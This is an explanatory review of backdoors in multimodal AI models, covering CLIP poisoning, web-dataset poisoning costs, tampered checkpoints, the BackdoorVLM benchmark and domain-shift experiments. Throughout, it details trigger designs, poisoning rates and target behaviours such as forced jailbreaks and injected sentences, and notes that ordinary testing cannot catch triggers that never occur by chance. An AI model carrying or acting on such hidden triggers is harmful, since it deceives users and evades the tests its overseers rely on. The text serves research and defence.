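# Why backdoors in multimodal AI models work outside their training conditions and pass standard tests

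## What a backdoor in a multimodal model is and how it is usually tested

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a deliberately added hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect. Multimodal models handle more than one kind of input, most often images and text. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about scanned documents, search picture collections and screen uploads.

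Researchers have planted backdoors in multimodal models many times, but they have mostly tested them under the same conditions in which they planted them, with similar images, the same trigger and the same task. Conditions differ when a model is in use, and the backdoor may then weaken, or it may activate on inputs that nobody tested. Tests under the original conditions can't show which will happen.

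### The banana example

Suppose a company trains a model to write captions, and an attacker gets some altered examples into the training data. Each one is an ordinary photograph with a small checkered patch over one corner and the caption "banana". The trained model captions photographs of a dog and a bus correctly, but when the patch is in the corner, it captions both as "banana".

The patch is the trigger, and the caption "banana" is the target behaviour, which is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, or M / (M + N) for M altered examples and N clean ones. Altering 300 examples in a set of 3 million gives a rate of 0.01%. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) also used a patch as the trigger and "banana"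 as the target in its experiments.

A more formal definition comes from work on language models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) writes p(y | x) for the probability that a model gives output y to input x, and calls the model a sleeper agent if it follows two different policies:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger

p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

The two cases are less distinct in real models than in theory. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments of a trigger phrase often activated the backdoor too, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) was enough. Whether an input contains the trigger is therefore partly a matter of degree, and a test with the exact trigger covers only one of an unknown number of inputs that may activate the backdoor.

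Targeted poisoning is a closely related attack that makes the model misread one particular picture without a trigger. It needs far fewer altered examples than a backdoor does. Some of the most alarming figures about poisoned web data are for targeted poisoning and do not necessarily apply to backdoors.

### The parts of the models

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a pair of encoders. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), the other does the same for a piece of text, and training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. It works on batches of N image-caption pairs. Write s(j, k) for the similarity between image j and caption k. For each image j, training lowers the quantity

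−log [ exp(s(j, j) / τ) / Σ exp(s(j, k) / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all N captions in the batch and τ is a scale factor that the model adjusts as it trains. The quantity is small when the image lies much nearer to its own caption than to the others. A second term does the same with images and captions exchanged. The outcome is a shared embedding space, one vector space that holds both kinds of input.

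This procedure does not define categories such as "dog" or "bus". To classify a picture with CLIP, a user writes candidate captions ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a bus") and picks the one whose vector is nearest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification. Another user may discard the text encoder and train a small new classifier on the image vectors, and a third may use the vectors to search or rank a collection. The model's weights are the same in each case, but the deployment interface, which is the way an application uses them, differs.

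A backdoor in such a model alters the vectors it produces. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, describe it as manipulating the geometry of the embedding space, before any final decision. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measured the effect in a backdoored CLIP model. Two unrelated pictures that both carried the patch had a similarity of 0.78, where 1 is the maximum, compared with typically about 0.1 for two ordinary pictures. The patch had moved very different images close together in the embedding space, and how that region was interpreted depended on the application.

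A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It has three main parts. An image encoder, often from a CLIP-style model, turns the picture into vectors. A connector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, which processes them alongside the user's words and writes the answer. Developers train the assembled system on examples that pair an image and a request with a good response, a stage called instruction tuning. They commonly update the connector and the language model and leave the image encoder frozen.

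The training stage that is poisoned therefore determines which parts of the model can contain the backdoor. Poisoned CLIP training can put it in the image encoder, and any system later built on that encoder may inherit it. Poisoned instruction tuning with a frozen encoder can only change the parts of the model that come after the encoder.

### Web-scraped training data

An attacker can try to tamper with CLIP-style training by altering what developers scrape from the web. Before 2021 this looked unrealistic. Earlier clean-label attacks on supervised image classifiers, in which the attacker alters pictures but leaves their labels correct, had needed about 1% of the training data on average. Carlini and Terzis estimated that, at the rates of earlier attacks on supervised models, an attacker would have to change a million images in CLIP's own training set.

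They then trained CLIP-style models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web, and found that poisoning 0.01% of the set, or 300 images, was enough for many of their backdoors. With that many poisoned images, adding the patch to an image made the model assign it to the attacker's chosen class about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. None of the models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on ordinary images. In further runs, 300 poisoned images had about the same effect whether the training set had 50,000 examples or 3 million, so the poisoning rate alone is a poor measure of the danger.

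Huang and colleagues later reported a success rate of 100% with a patch at the same 0.01%. The two experiments differ in how closely the poisoned captions matched the wording of the test, which probably explains part of the gap. If so, the reported success rate of even the best-known attack depends on how similar the test is to the poisoned data.

In 2021, Carlini and Terzis also found that moving the patch at test time weakened the backdoor's effect when the patch had always been in one corner during training and there were few poisoned examples. They reported, but did not explain, that some backdoored models failed in zero-shot classification while a new classifier trained on their image vectors did not.

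Their experiments assumed that an attacker could get altered examples into the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Large image-text datasets are usually lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately, so whoever controls an address can change the image after the list is published. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of several hundred million pairs. They bought some of the addresses, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

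This attacker controls pictures but not captions, and so is weaker than the one Carlini and Terzis assumed. The 2023 experiments under that restriction tested targeted poisoning. With 1,000 replaced images, the model misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. The closest evidence for a backdoor comes from Huang and colleagues, who put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned the target. At a poisoning rate of 0.07%, the backdoor worked on 95% of triggered images with one type of image encoder (ResNet-50) and on 19% with another (ViT-B-16). The web route is cheap, but whether it produces a usable backdoor depends a good deal on the model.

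Developers can also defend the training data. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted the recommended check that a downloaded picture is still the one originally listed. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned examples stand apart from their neighbours in the embedding space. Their defence, which requires access to the training data, was to remove the most isolated 10% of a poisoned dataset and retrain. This brought the attack's success rate below 1% for most triggers and hardly affected ordinary accuracy.

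### Instruction-tuning data and downloaded checkpoints

Instruction-tuning sets are much smaller than web scrapes, and the poisoning rates in experiments are much higher. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on VLMs, allows up to 5%. These experiments show that poisoned examples can implant a backdoor once they are in the set, but not how an outsider would get them in. The most likely attacker is someone who compiles such a dataset or contributes a large part of it. There is no cost estimate to compare with the $60 for poisoning a web scrape.

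A checkpoint is a saved set of model weights that others can download and reuse. An attacker who publishes a tampered checkpoint does not need to insert anything into another party's data, or even have the model's original training data. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) demonstrates backdoors in image captioning and visual question answering that were created without access to the original training set.

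The cost of planting a backdoor has also fallen. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cost of under $30 per backdoor for several open-weight VLMs. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a backdoor method for AI agents that also involves no retraining.

Getting people to use the tampered copy is still hard. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, cites PoisonGPT as a precedent. It describes how a model altered to give false information went up on a public hub and looked just like the genuine one. AISLE says this happened "in the wild", but PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and it used a text model rather than a multimodal one.

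### Backdoored models in real use

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a multimodal model in real use with a backdoor deliberately put into its weights. Three findings come close but fall short in different ways.

Carlini and colleagues searched two web image datasets for addresses that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one clear match in Conceptual Captions, where the new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. The snapshots date from 2021 and 2022, and the search could detect only this method of poisoning.

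*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious language models, with 2,428 downloads between them. In some of them, a phrase in the user's message set off the attack, so from outside they behaved much like backdoored models. But the trigger was in the chat template, a small program in the model file that assembles the text the model receives, and not in the learned weights. Microsoft also distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners can look for, from tampering with its weights. Düzgün's tool inspects templates and surplus bytes in the file. It would have missed a backdoor in the weights, so the count of five doesn't measure how many of those exist.

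The third finding concerns the weights of a multimodal model, but nobody planted anything in them. Huang and colleagues noticed that Conceptual Captions contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption, roughly 0.03% of the set. They suspected that models trained on such data had accidentally learned the cake as a trigger. They tested a publicly released OpenCLIP model using trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that makes a model behave as if a backdoor had been activated. The search produced a cake-like pattern, and pasting it onto test images made the model assign 98.92% of them to the corresponding class. Trigger inversion can also find patterns that owe their strength to the search itself, so this figure alone doesn't show that the model learned the trigger from its training data. However, the pattern's resemblance to the repeated picture makes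 that explanation fairly convincing. The cake trigger isn't a backdoor under the definition used here, because no one intended it, but it shows that a released model can carry a strong triggered behaviour without its makers or users noticing.

### The usual test and its two numbers

Experimenters almost always report a pair of figures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour:

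ASR = (triggered inputs with the target behaviour) / (all triggered inputs)

In the banana example, an evaluator puts the patch on each of 1,000 photographs and counts the captions that read "banana". The count should exclude photographs of real bananas.

Clean performance is the model's average score on inputs without a trigger:

clean performance = (1/n) × Σ score(output for input i, correct answer for input i)

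For a classifier, each output scores 1 or 0, and the average is the model's accuracy. For captioning, the score measures how closely the output matches human-written captions. A careful evaluation adds a third figure, how often the target behaviour appears without the trigger, because a model that outputs "banana" for every input would also have a perfect ASR.

The attacker wants a high ASR and clean performance close to that of an untouched model. An evaluator can learn very little about the backdoor from clean performance. In Huang and colleagues' results for nine kinds of backdoor attack on the same ResNet-50 design, the ASR ranged from 67.3% to 100%, while accuracy on clean images stayed between 16.2% and 17.1%. The accuracy was low because the models had to choose among 1,000 categories after training on a small dataset.

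The ASR can vary from one training run to the next, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models for each setting to get stable estimates, which took nearly ten thousand hours of processor time. For their later comparisons they switched to a measure that needs fewer models. It measures how much more similar two images become when both carry the patch, relative to the normal spread of similarities. This measure predicts misclassification well and does not depend on any one set of class names, but it still requires the patch.

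That requirement separates two questions that the usual pair of figures tends to combine. The first is how well a given trigger works on a given model. An evaluator who has the trigger can answer this by counting how often it works, which is called a known-trigger test. The second is whether a model contains a backdoor at all when the evaluator hasn't been told what the trigger might be. Answering this is called model-level detection. The organisers of the US research programme TrojAI built large sets of clean and compromised models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart (Resilience Media, 2026). *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) still calls for more research because the problem is difficult.

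An attack success rate (ASR) of 100% means that the attack worked, and a drop to zero after a defence means that this trigger no longer works on the tested inputs. Neither figure helps someone decide whether a checkpoint downloaded from a stranger is safe, yet papers on attacks and defences report both as evidence about security in general.

### What ten thousand clean tests establish

One way to check a downloaded model for a backdoor is to test it on many ordinary inputs and see whether it ever misbehaves. Elementary probability shows how likely this is to reveal a backdoor.

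Let r be the true rate at which the model fails on inputs of a certain kind. If an evaluator draws n such inputs independently and at random, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − r)^n. Values of r that make this chance smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with a spotless result, so the 95% upper bound on r is the value at which

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

For small r, the left side is nearly e^(−rn), which gives r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n, or about 3/n. If ten thousand tests produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

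The bound is sound, but it holds only for the distribution from which the evaluator sampled. Suppose that the trigger occurs by chance once in a million ordinary inputs. The probability that at least one of the 10,000 test inputs contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases the evaluator never meets the trigger and learns nothing about what it does. To have a 95% chance of meeting it once, the evaluator would need about 3 million inputs.

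The spotless result and the working backdoor do not even contradict each other. If the trigger has frequency q among ordinary inputs, and the model shows the target behaviour at rate b without it, the overall rate of the target behaviour is

r = q × ASR + (1 − q) × b

If q is one in a million, the ASR is 100% and b is zero, then r is 0.0001%, which is 300 times smaller than the bound. The model does fail on fewer than 0.03% of ordinary inputs, but anyone with the patch can control it. An attacker can send the trigger deliberately, so they have every reason to choose one that never occurs by chance. In that case q is zero, and no amount of ordinary testing will reveal the backdoor.

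The same caution applies to tests that include a trigger. If an evaluator puts the known patch on 1,000 photographs and gets no "banana" outputs, the ASR is below about 0.3% for that patch, in that position, on similar photographs. The result doesn't bound the ASR for drawings or for a patch of another colour.

### Six assumptions

The usual protocol relies on six assumptions about how the test relates to the model's later use. Each is a reasonable simplification for a first experiment, and whether it matters depends on the case.

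1. The data are the same. Test images and questions come from the same kind of source as the poisoned examples. A difference between the two is a domain shift, for instance when the attacker used holiday photographs and the users upload X-rays.
2. The trigger is the same. The patch in the test has the size, colour and position of the patch in training. Any departure from this is a trigger shift.
3. The input type is the same. If the attacker planted the backdoor through images, the evaluator looks for it in images, although the model also accepts text.
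4. The application is the same. A model that the experimenter poisoned and tested as a classifier may later serve as a search engine or as the image encoder of a VLM.
5. The weights are the same. The evaluator tests the checkpoint as the attacker left it, whereas many users train a model further on their own clean data before they put it to work.
6. The trigger is known. The evaluator holds the patch and can put it on a picture. A person who has downloaded a checkpoint usually holds nothing except the checkpoint.

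## A current benchmark: what BackdoorVLM measures

*BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark from November 2025, makes nearly all of these assumptions to make attacks easier to compare. Results from earlier papers on VLM backdoors were hard to compare because the papers used different models, aims and degrees of attacker control over training. The benchmark keeps almost everything constant except the trigger and the target behaviour.

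BackdoorVLM covers 12 attacks, of which three put the trigger in the text, five in the image and four in both. The researchers tested them on two open VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each pairing of attack and target behaviour, they fine-tuned the original model, with its image encoder frozen, on 20,000 clean examples and, in the main tests, about 200 poisoned ones (roughly 1%). The clean examples came from COCO (photographs with human captions), VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and LLaVA-Instruct (dialogues about photographs).

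There are five target behaviours:

- Targeted refusal: the model answers any request with one fixed sentence of apology.
- Malicious injection: the model answers normally and then adds a sentence of the attacker's choosing.
- Jailbreak: the model complies with harmful requests that it should refuse.
- Concept substitution: the model calls one thing by another's name. In the tests, a car becomes a banana.
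- Perceptual hijack: the model responds as if it were looking at a different picture, in the tests the Mona Lisa.

BackdoorVLM counts a refusal only if it matches the fixed sentence word for word, and counts a jailbreak if the answer opens with "Sure, here is". A refusal score of 0.0% therefore means the exact sentence never appeared, and a model that refused in other words would get the same score.

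### Attack success and ordinary scores

The table gives the ASR in per cent for four of the 12 attacks, with LLaVA's figure before the slash and Qwen's after it.

| Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in the text | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 100.0 | 73.0 / 77.5 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| Small patch on the image | 0.0 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.3 / 37.2 | 17.1 / 19.9 | 0.6 / 3.0 |
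| Picture blended over the image | 97.3 / 64.3 | 93.5 / 29.9 | 95.4 / 69.0 | 70.2 / 36.3 | 93.8 / 72.2 |
| Word and patch together | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.6 | 77.5 / 38.8 | 98.7 / 98.5 |

A single trigger word made LLaVA refuse every time, and the model never gave that refusal without it. The model scored 75.2 on visual question answering, compared with 76.7 in the row the benchmark labels "Clean". Text triggers worked almost as well for the other behaviours, except concept substitution, which requires the model to change one noun in an otherwise accurate answer.

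As with Huang and colleagues' CLIP models, you cannot tell these models apart by their ordinary scores. The 51 poisoned versions of LLaVA in the main results have attack success rates from 0% to 100%, but all of them score between 75.1 and 75.3 on visual question answering and between 125.6 and 126.8 on captions. In the refusal tests, the model that always responds to the trigger word scores 75.2 on visual question answering, and the one that never responds to the patch scores 75.3. About 99% of the training examples are ordinary requests with ordinary answers, much like the benchmark questions, which never include the trigger.

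### The missing control

*BackdoorVLM* describes the 1.5-point loss in question answering as a minor degradation, but the loss may not come entirely from the backdoor. It is measured against the "Clean" row, which is the original model before fine-tuning. The poisoned models were fine-tuned on 20,000 clean examples as well as 200 poisoned ones, so the comparison mixes the effects of both. Isolating the backdoor's effect would require a model fine-tuned only on the clean examples, which the benchmark doesn't include.

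The caption scores show how much the extra training can change results by itself. LLaVA's score rises from 106.1 to about 126 and Qwen's from 37.6 to about 138, and a backdoor is not a plausible cause of either gain. The score is CIDEr, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes as a consensus-based metric designed for image captioning. It rewards a caption for sharing its wording with several human captions of the same picture. The original Qwen probably scores badly because it writes in a different style, and training on COCO captions teaches it the style of the test. *MIRCaps* (2026) similarly found that small VLMs wrote shorter captions, closer to the dataset's own, after fine-tuning. BackdoorVLM warns that CIDEr can shift substantially for this reason, but it doesn't extend the warning to the question-answering score.

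Two of their own results suggest that they should have. Models in which the backdoor failed lost the same 1.5 points as models in which it worked. And an attack called BadVision, which alters only the image encoder and involves no training on captions, left LLaVA with scores of 105.4 and 76.5, almost the same as the original model's, though its backdoor still worked on 52.7% of triggered inputs. The scores also vary for no obvious reason. What appears to be the same refusal experiment at 5% poisoning occurs twice in the further tests, with question-answering scores of 75.2 and 74.2.

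*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does include a control fine-tuned on clean data. It tests VLMs that fill in a masked answer over several steps instead of writing it word by word. The control version of one such model, LLaDA-V, averaged 60.57 over six benchmarks. Three backdoored versions averaged between 59.88 and 60.55, with attack success rates of 92.5% to 98.5%. A second model, LaViDa, lost about two points on the only benchmark reported for it. A backdoor may therefore lower benchmark scores somewhat, although these experiments used poisoning rates of 20% or more.

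In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) filtered most of the poisoned examples out of four training sets and retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from between 82.8% and 99.9% to at most 1.4%. Ordinary scores fell on two datasets and rose on the other two, by less than three points each. This is close to the comparison that *BackdoorVLM* lacks, and it shows no consistent loss of ordinary performance.

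The lack of a control also affects the jailbreak results. The original LLaVA complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests. After poisoning with a text trigger, it complied with 0.0% of them when the trigger was absent and at least 99.7% when it was present. The researchers had included refusals of untriggered harmful requests in the training data to keep the backdoor specific to the trigger. As a result, the backdoored model would appear much safer than the original on an ordinary safety test.

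### What a failed trigger shows

Results for image triggers depend heavily on the trigger and the model. On LLaVA, the small patch produced the refusal in 0.0% of cases, while a picture blended over the whole image produced it in 97.3%. On Qwen, the same blended picture produced it in 64.3%. BackdoorVLM proposes that models learn a change to a large area more easily than a patch. Its attention maps also suggest that part of the blended pattern may be enough to activate the backdoor.

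The patch did poorly on LLaVA at first because there were too few poisoned examples, so testing the patch alone could have wrongly suggested that the model resists image backdoors. When the researchers raised the poisoning rate to about 5%, the same patch caused refusals 99.0% of the time. Rong and colleagues, who poisoned 10% of their data, also got high success rates from a small black square.

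An attack can also fail because it doesn't suit the task. Shadowcast scored 0.0% on both models, but it was designed for swaps between similar things, and the benchmark used it to replace cars with bananas.

Some of the failures are only partial. In the jailbreak test, the LLaVA model trained with the patch complied with 32.3% of harmful requests when the patch was present and 26.1% when it was absent, a difference of only 6.2 percentage points. In the concept substitution test, the patch-trained LLaVA called cars bananas 11.2% of the time without the trigger, whereas the versions trained with text triggers never did so without their triggers. The patch-trained model had apparently learned the target behaviour without learning when to show it. An evaluator who asked ordinary questions about cars would catch this backdoor but miss those that activate only when triggered.

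A failed trigger is even weaker evidence that a particular checkpoint is clean, because a model that ignores a patch may still respond to a word, as happened in one of the tests of combined triggers.

### Text outweighs the image in combined triggers

In the simplest of these tests, LLaVA learned to refuse from examples that always paired a trigger word with a patch. When each was presented alone, the word caused a refusal 100% of the time and the patch 0.0%. An evaluator who knew only about the patch, and tested it alone, would have missed the backdoor.

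The pattern was similar for injection and jailbreak on both models. The image contributed more when the target behaviour concerned what the picture shows. With an attack called MABA, concept substitution on LLaVA worked 47.7% of the time with the text half of the trigger alone, 8.3% with the image half alone and 62.5% with both.

These figures alone don't show that the text kept the model from learning the image trigger, because the same patch had also failed as the only trigger at this poisoning rate. Training for up to five passes through the data gives better evidence. The patch became effective as the only trigger for text-related behaviours such as refusal, but it stayed near 0% as half of a combined trigger. A likely reason is that once the model can predict the attacker's response from the word, its training error on those examples is close to zero, so further training does little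 to teach it the patch.

Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, had already found that their models learned a trigger word far more easily than a patch. They suspected that the frozen object detector that processed each picture first was the cause, since it might distort or lose the patch. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) reports that text triggers dominate in image generators too.

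Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, measured a related imbalance in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two models in the benchmark. A VLM splits images into tokens as well as text, and attention is the weight it gives to each token as it writes. They calculated

(average attention per text token) / (average attention per image token)

In the last layers, the ratio was 15.63 for LLaVA and 33.10 for Qwen. This might give a trigger word an advantage, but Wu and colleagues caution that attention figures are diagnostic and don't establish causes. Image tokens are also so numerous that they still received 54.4% of the total attention in Qwen. A patch can also attract attention once a model has learned it. Rong and colleagues found that their backdoored models focused most of their attention on the patch and little on the rest of the picture.

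The text half of a trigger doesn't always have this much effect on its own. BackdoorVLM repeated the tests with additional training examples that paired only half of the trigger with the normal answer. In the VL-Trojan attack on LLaVA, the text half alone then caused refusals in only 9.3% of cases, compared with 98.8% for both halves together. With the simple word and patch, the word alone still caused refusals in 79.1% of cases. A search through text alone would probably expose the word-and-patch backdoor but could easily miss the VL-Trojan one.

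### Which part of the model holds the backdoor

BackdoorVLM kept the image encoder frozen in its main tests. In further tests on LLaVA, using the patch and a 5% poisoning rate, it varied which parts of the model were trained. This made almost no difference for refusal, where the ASR was 99.8% when only the image encoder was trained and 99.6% when only the language model was trained.

The choice of which part to train mattered more for behaviours that depend on the picture. Perceptual hijack worked 85.6% of the time after training the image encoder and 45.7% after training the language model, which makes sense because the attack targets how the model perceives the image. Concept substitution worked better after training the language model (64.0%) than the image encoder (41.4%). Training the whole model gave the highest success rates in both cases, 98.4% for perceptual hijack and 77.1% for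 concept substitution.

LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, was also enough, producing refusals 99.5% of the time when applied to the language model and connector. Using a frozen image encoder from a trusted source therefore gives a developer little protection against poisoned instruction data. Checking only the language model would be equally unsafe, since the encoder can hold most of these backdoors by itself.

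### What the suite keeps fixed

BackdoorVLM tests every attack with the same trigger used in training. Some words and patches appear in random positions, but the words and patches themselves don't change. The test questions are about photographs from the same collection as the training photographs. This is true even for MABA, which comes from *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a study of what happens when the training and test data differ.

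BackdoorVLM also tests each model right after poisoning, with no further training on clean data. It tests only captioning and question answering, and does not reuse the model's image encoder in a search engine or classifier.

BackdoorVLM is intended as a standardised way to implement and compare attacks, and it serves that purpose well. The paper acknowledges that the suite lacks robust support for work on defences, including detecting poisoned data and removing backdoors. The backdoored models it promises to release could be useful for testing model-level detection, but only alongside models fine-tuned on clean data. If the original LLaVA and Qwen were the only clean examples, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising models that write captions in the style of COCO, without being able to find a backdoor. The collection of 840 models that Walmer and colleagues released in 2021 contains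 both clean and backdoored models.

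## When users' images and questions differ from the poisoned data

Attackers who poison a training set usually can't choose what users will later upload, so real attacks normally involve some domain shift. Liang and colleagues measured its effect on ten older attacks. Some failed almost completely, and others were hardly affected.

### How the experiment created a shift

Liang and colleagues worked mainly with OpenFlamingo, an open VLM. They fine-tuned it to describe images, and added a trigger and an answer about a banana to 5% of the training examples. Six of the ten attacks put a trigger in the image, and the other four used text alone. One of the six image attacks also used a trigger word.

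The researchers created the shift by altering the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. An image generator redrew the training pictures in an expressionist style, with vivid colours and simplified forms, or in a "realist" style, with muted colours and fine detail. In other versions of the training set, a language model lengthened or shortened the questions or answers. The researchers then tested the models on ordinary photographs from COCO and from Flickr30K, another collection of captioned photographs. The unusual pictures in this experiment are therefore the attacker's rather than the users'.

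They measured the size of each shift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. CLIP first calculated how similar each image was to its text, which gave every dataset a distribution of similarities. If F(x) is the share of pairs in the original set with a similarity of at most x, and G(x) is the same share in the altered set, then

KS = the largest value of |F(x) − G(x)| over all x

The statistic is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It was about 0.60 for both sets of restyled images, 0.38 to 0.39 for the reworded questions, and 0.14 and 0.28 for the reworded answers.

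This measure captures only how well images match their text, which is a small part of how two datasets can differ. The values for the two restyled sets are almost equal, at 0.597 and 0.604. Yet one trigger worked on 51.48% of COCO photographs after training on the expressionist set and on 1.00% after training on the realist set. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to a greater mismatch in the realist set, but a gap of 0.007 is hardly evidence of that.

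### The generalisation score

The paper introduces a score called ASR-G for how well an attack survives a shift, and prints it as

ASR-G = min[ 1 + (ASR_k − ASR_t) / max(ASR_k, ASR_t), 1 ]

It defines ASR_k as the success rate on the attacker's data and ASR_t as the success rate on the user's data. Under those definitions, a backdoor that fails on the user's data would score well. If a patch works on 96% of the attacker's pictures and 7.68% of the user's, the fraction is (96 − 7.68) / 96 = 0.92, the sum is 1.92, and the cap reduces it to 1, the best possible score.

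The results table instead gives a score of 0.08 to a patch with an ASR of 7.68%. That fits if the first term is the success of the attack trained on shifted data, and the second is the success of the same attack trained on the original data, with the same test photographs in both cases. If the original figure was 96%, for example,

1 + (7.68 − 96) / 96 = 0.08

Any original figure above about 90% gives the same rounded score. With the terms in this order, the formula simplifies to

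ASR-G = min(ASR after shifted training / ASR after original training, 1)

The score is thus the fraction of an attack's success that survives the shift, capped at 1, so it doesn't reflect any improvement. DualKey, which combines a patch with a trigger word, had a success rate of 39.94% on COCO after realist training and scored 0.52, which implies an original success rate of about 77%. After expressionist training its success rate was 97.36%, so the attack had apparently become stronger, but its score was capped at 1.00.

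A ratio can also make a weak attack look strong, so the success rates are more informative than the scores. One of the text attacks rewrites the user's question in the style of Shakespeare. After training on shortened questions, it worked on only 23.52% of Flickr30K inputs, but it scored 0.93 because its success rate had been almost as low to begin with.

### Results with restyled images

The table gives the ASR in per cent on ordinary photographs, with COCO before the slash and Flickr30K after it.

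| Trigger | Expressionist training | Realist training |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 7.68 / 12.60 | 14.32 / 22.50 |
| Picture blended over the image | 99.20 / 98.70 | 98.42 / 96.90 |
| Smooth, low-frequency pattern | 51.48 / 59.20 | 1.00 / 0.10 |
| Slight warping of the image | 0.84 / 0.20 | 0.86 / 0.50 |
| Pattern generated for each image | 32.70 / 7.90 | 7.50 / 8.90 |
| DualKey (patch and trigger word) | 97.36 / 96.90 | 39.94 / 48.60 |

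After training on expressionist images, the patch worked on 7.68% of COCO photographs and the blended picture on 99.20%. Both would have appeared highly successful if the test images had matched the training style. Their scores for ordinary captions were again nearly identical, at 82.98 and 83.29.

Liang and colleagues then looked for the point at which the patch stops working, by mixing restyled pictures with original ones in the training set. These are its success rates on COCO:

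| Share of restyled pictures | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressionist | 99.52 | 99.22 | 98.58 | 92.63 | 87.56 | 7.68 |
| Realist | 99.50 | 93.76 | 91.30 | 85.96 | 44.50 | 14.32 |

When only 2% of the pictures in the expressionist set were ordinary, the patch still worked 87.56% of the time. If the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the mixture, a few of them were ordinary pictures, and the model may have learned the patch from those. Or it may have learned from the clean ordinary pictures that drawing style had nothing to do with the banana. The failure at 100% expressionist pictures is an extreme case, since developers tend to combine instruction data from many sources and a set with no ordinary pictures would be unusual. Other triggers were more fragile, and the warping trigger's success rate had already fallen to 11.40% when 80% of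 the pictures were expressionist.

Some of the figures look like noise. DualKey worked 1.20% of the time when 20% of the pictures were expressionist, and 99.34% of the time when 98% were. With realist pictures, its success rate fell from 91.20% at an 80% share to 1.24% at 98%, then rose to 39.94% at 100%. No obvious mechanism would produce this pattern, and the tables give one figure per setting with no measure of spread. The patch's collapse is more credible because it occurred with both styles and on both test collections.

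The researchers also tested a less artificial shift by adding noise, motion blur and snow to the images and changing their brightness. The ASR stayed at 95% to 100% for the blended picture, but was 3% to 50% for the low-frequency pattern and 22% to 24% for the pattern generated for each image. They did not test the patch this way.

### Results with reworded questions and answers

Changes in the text weakened the backdoors much less. When the training questions were longer or shorter than the users' questions, every text trigger except the Shakespearean style still worked on at least 96.93% of Flickr30K inputs. Triggers made of unusual characters worked most often, on at least 99.12% of inputs.

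The Shakespearean attack's success rate fell to 13.44% with the longer questions. The supplement lists an ASR-G of 0.01 for this result and cites it as evidence that the attack is highly sensitive to domain shift. That score can't be right, because the attack's other entries imply an original success rate of about 25%, which would give an ASR-G of about 0.53.

Rewording the training answers often made attacks more successful on COCO. On Flickr30K, eight of the ten triggers listed worked at least 92% of the time, whether the answers were longer or shorter. One of the eight, the warping trigger, worked over 96% of the time here but failed on more than 99% of photographs in the restyling experiment, so its weakness is specific to changes in the images.

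Training on shorter answers made the pattern generated for each image more effective on COCO but cut its success rate on Flickr30K to 26.11%, with a score of 0.54. Liang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a stronger preference for the trigger and the decline to a weaker link between the image and the shortened answer. These explanations assign opposite effects to the same change in the training data, so neither is very convincing without further tests.

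### Why some triggers survive

Liang and colleagues offer two general explanations. One is that a trigger survives if it is distinctive and does not depend on the model or the kind of data. The blended picture fits this well because it is the same for every image, and so do the unusual characters, which are rare in any sort of question. The warping and the low-frequency pattern are harder to separate from the image underneath, and they worked poorly after realist training.

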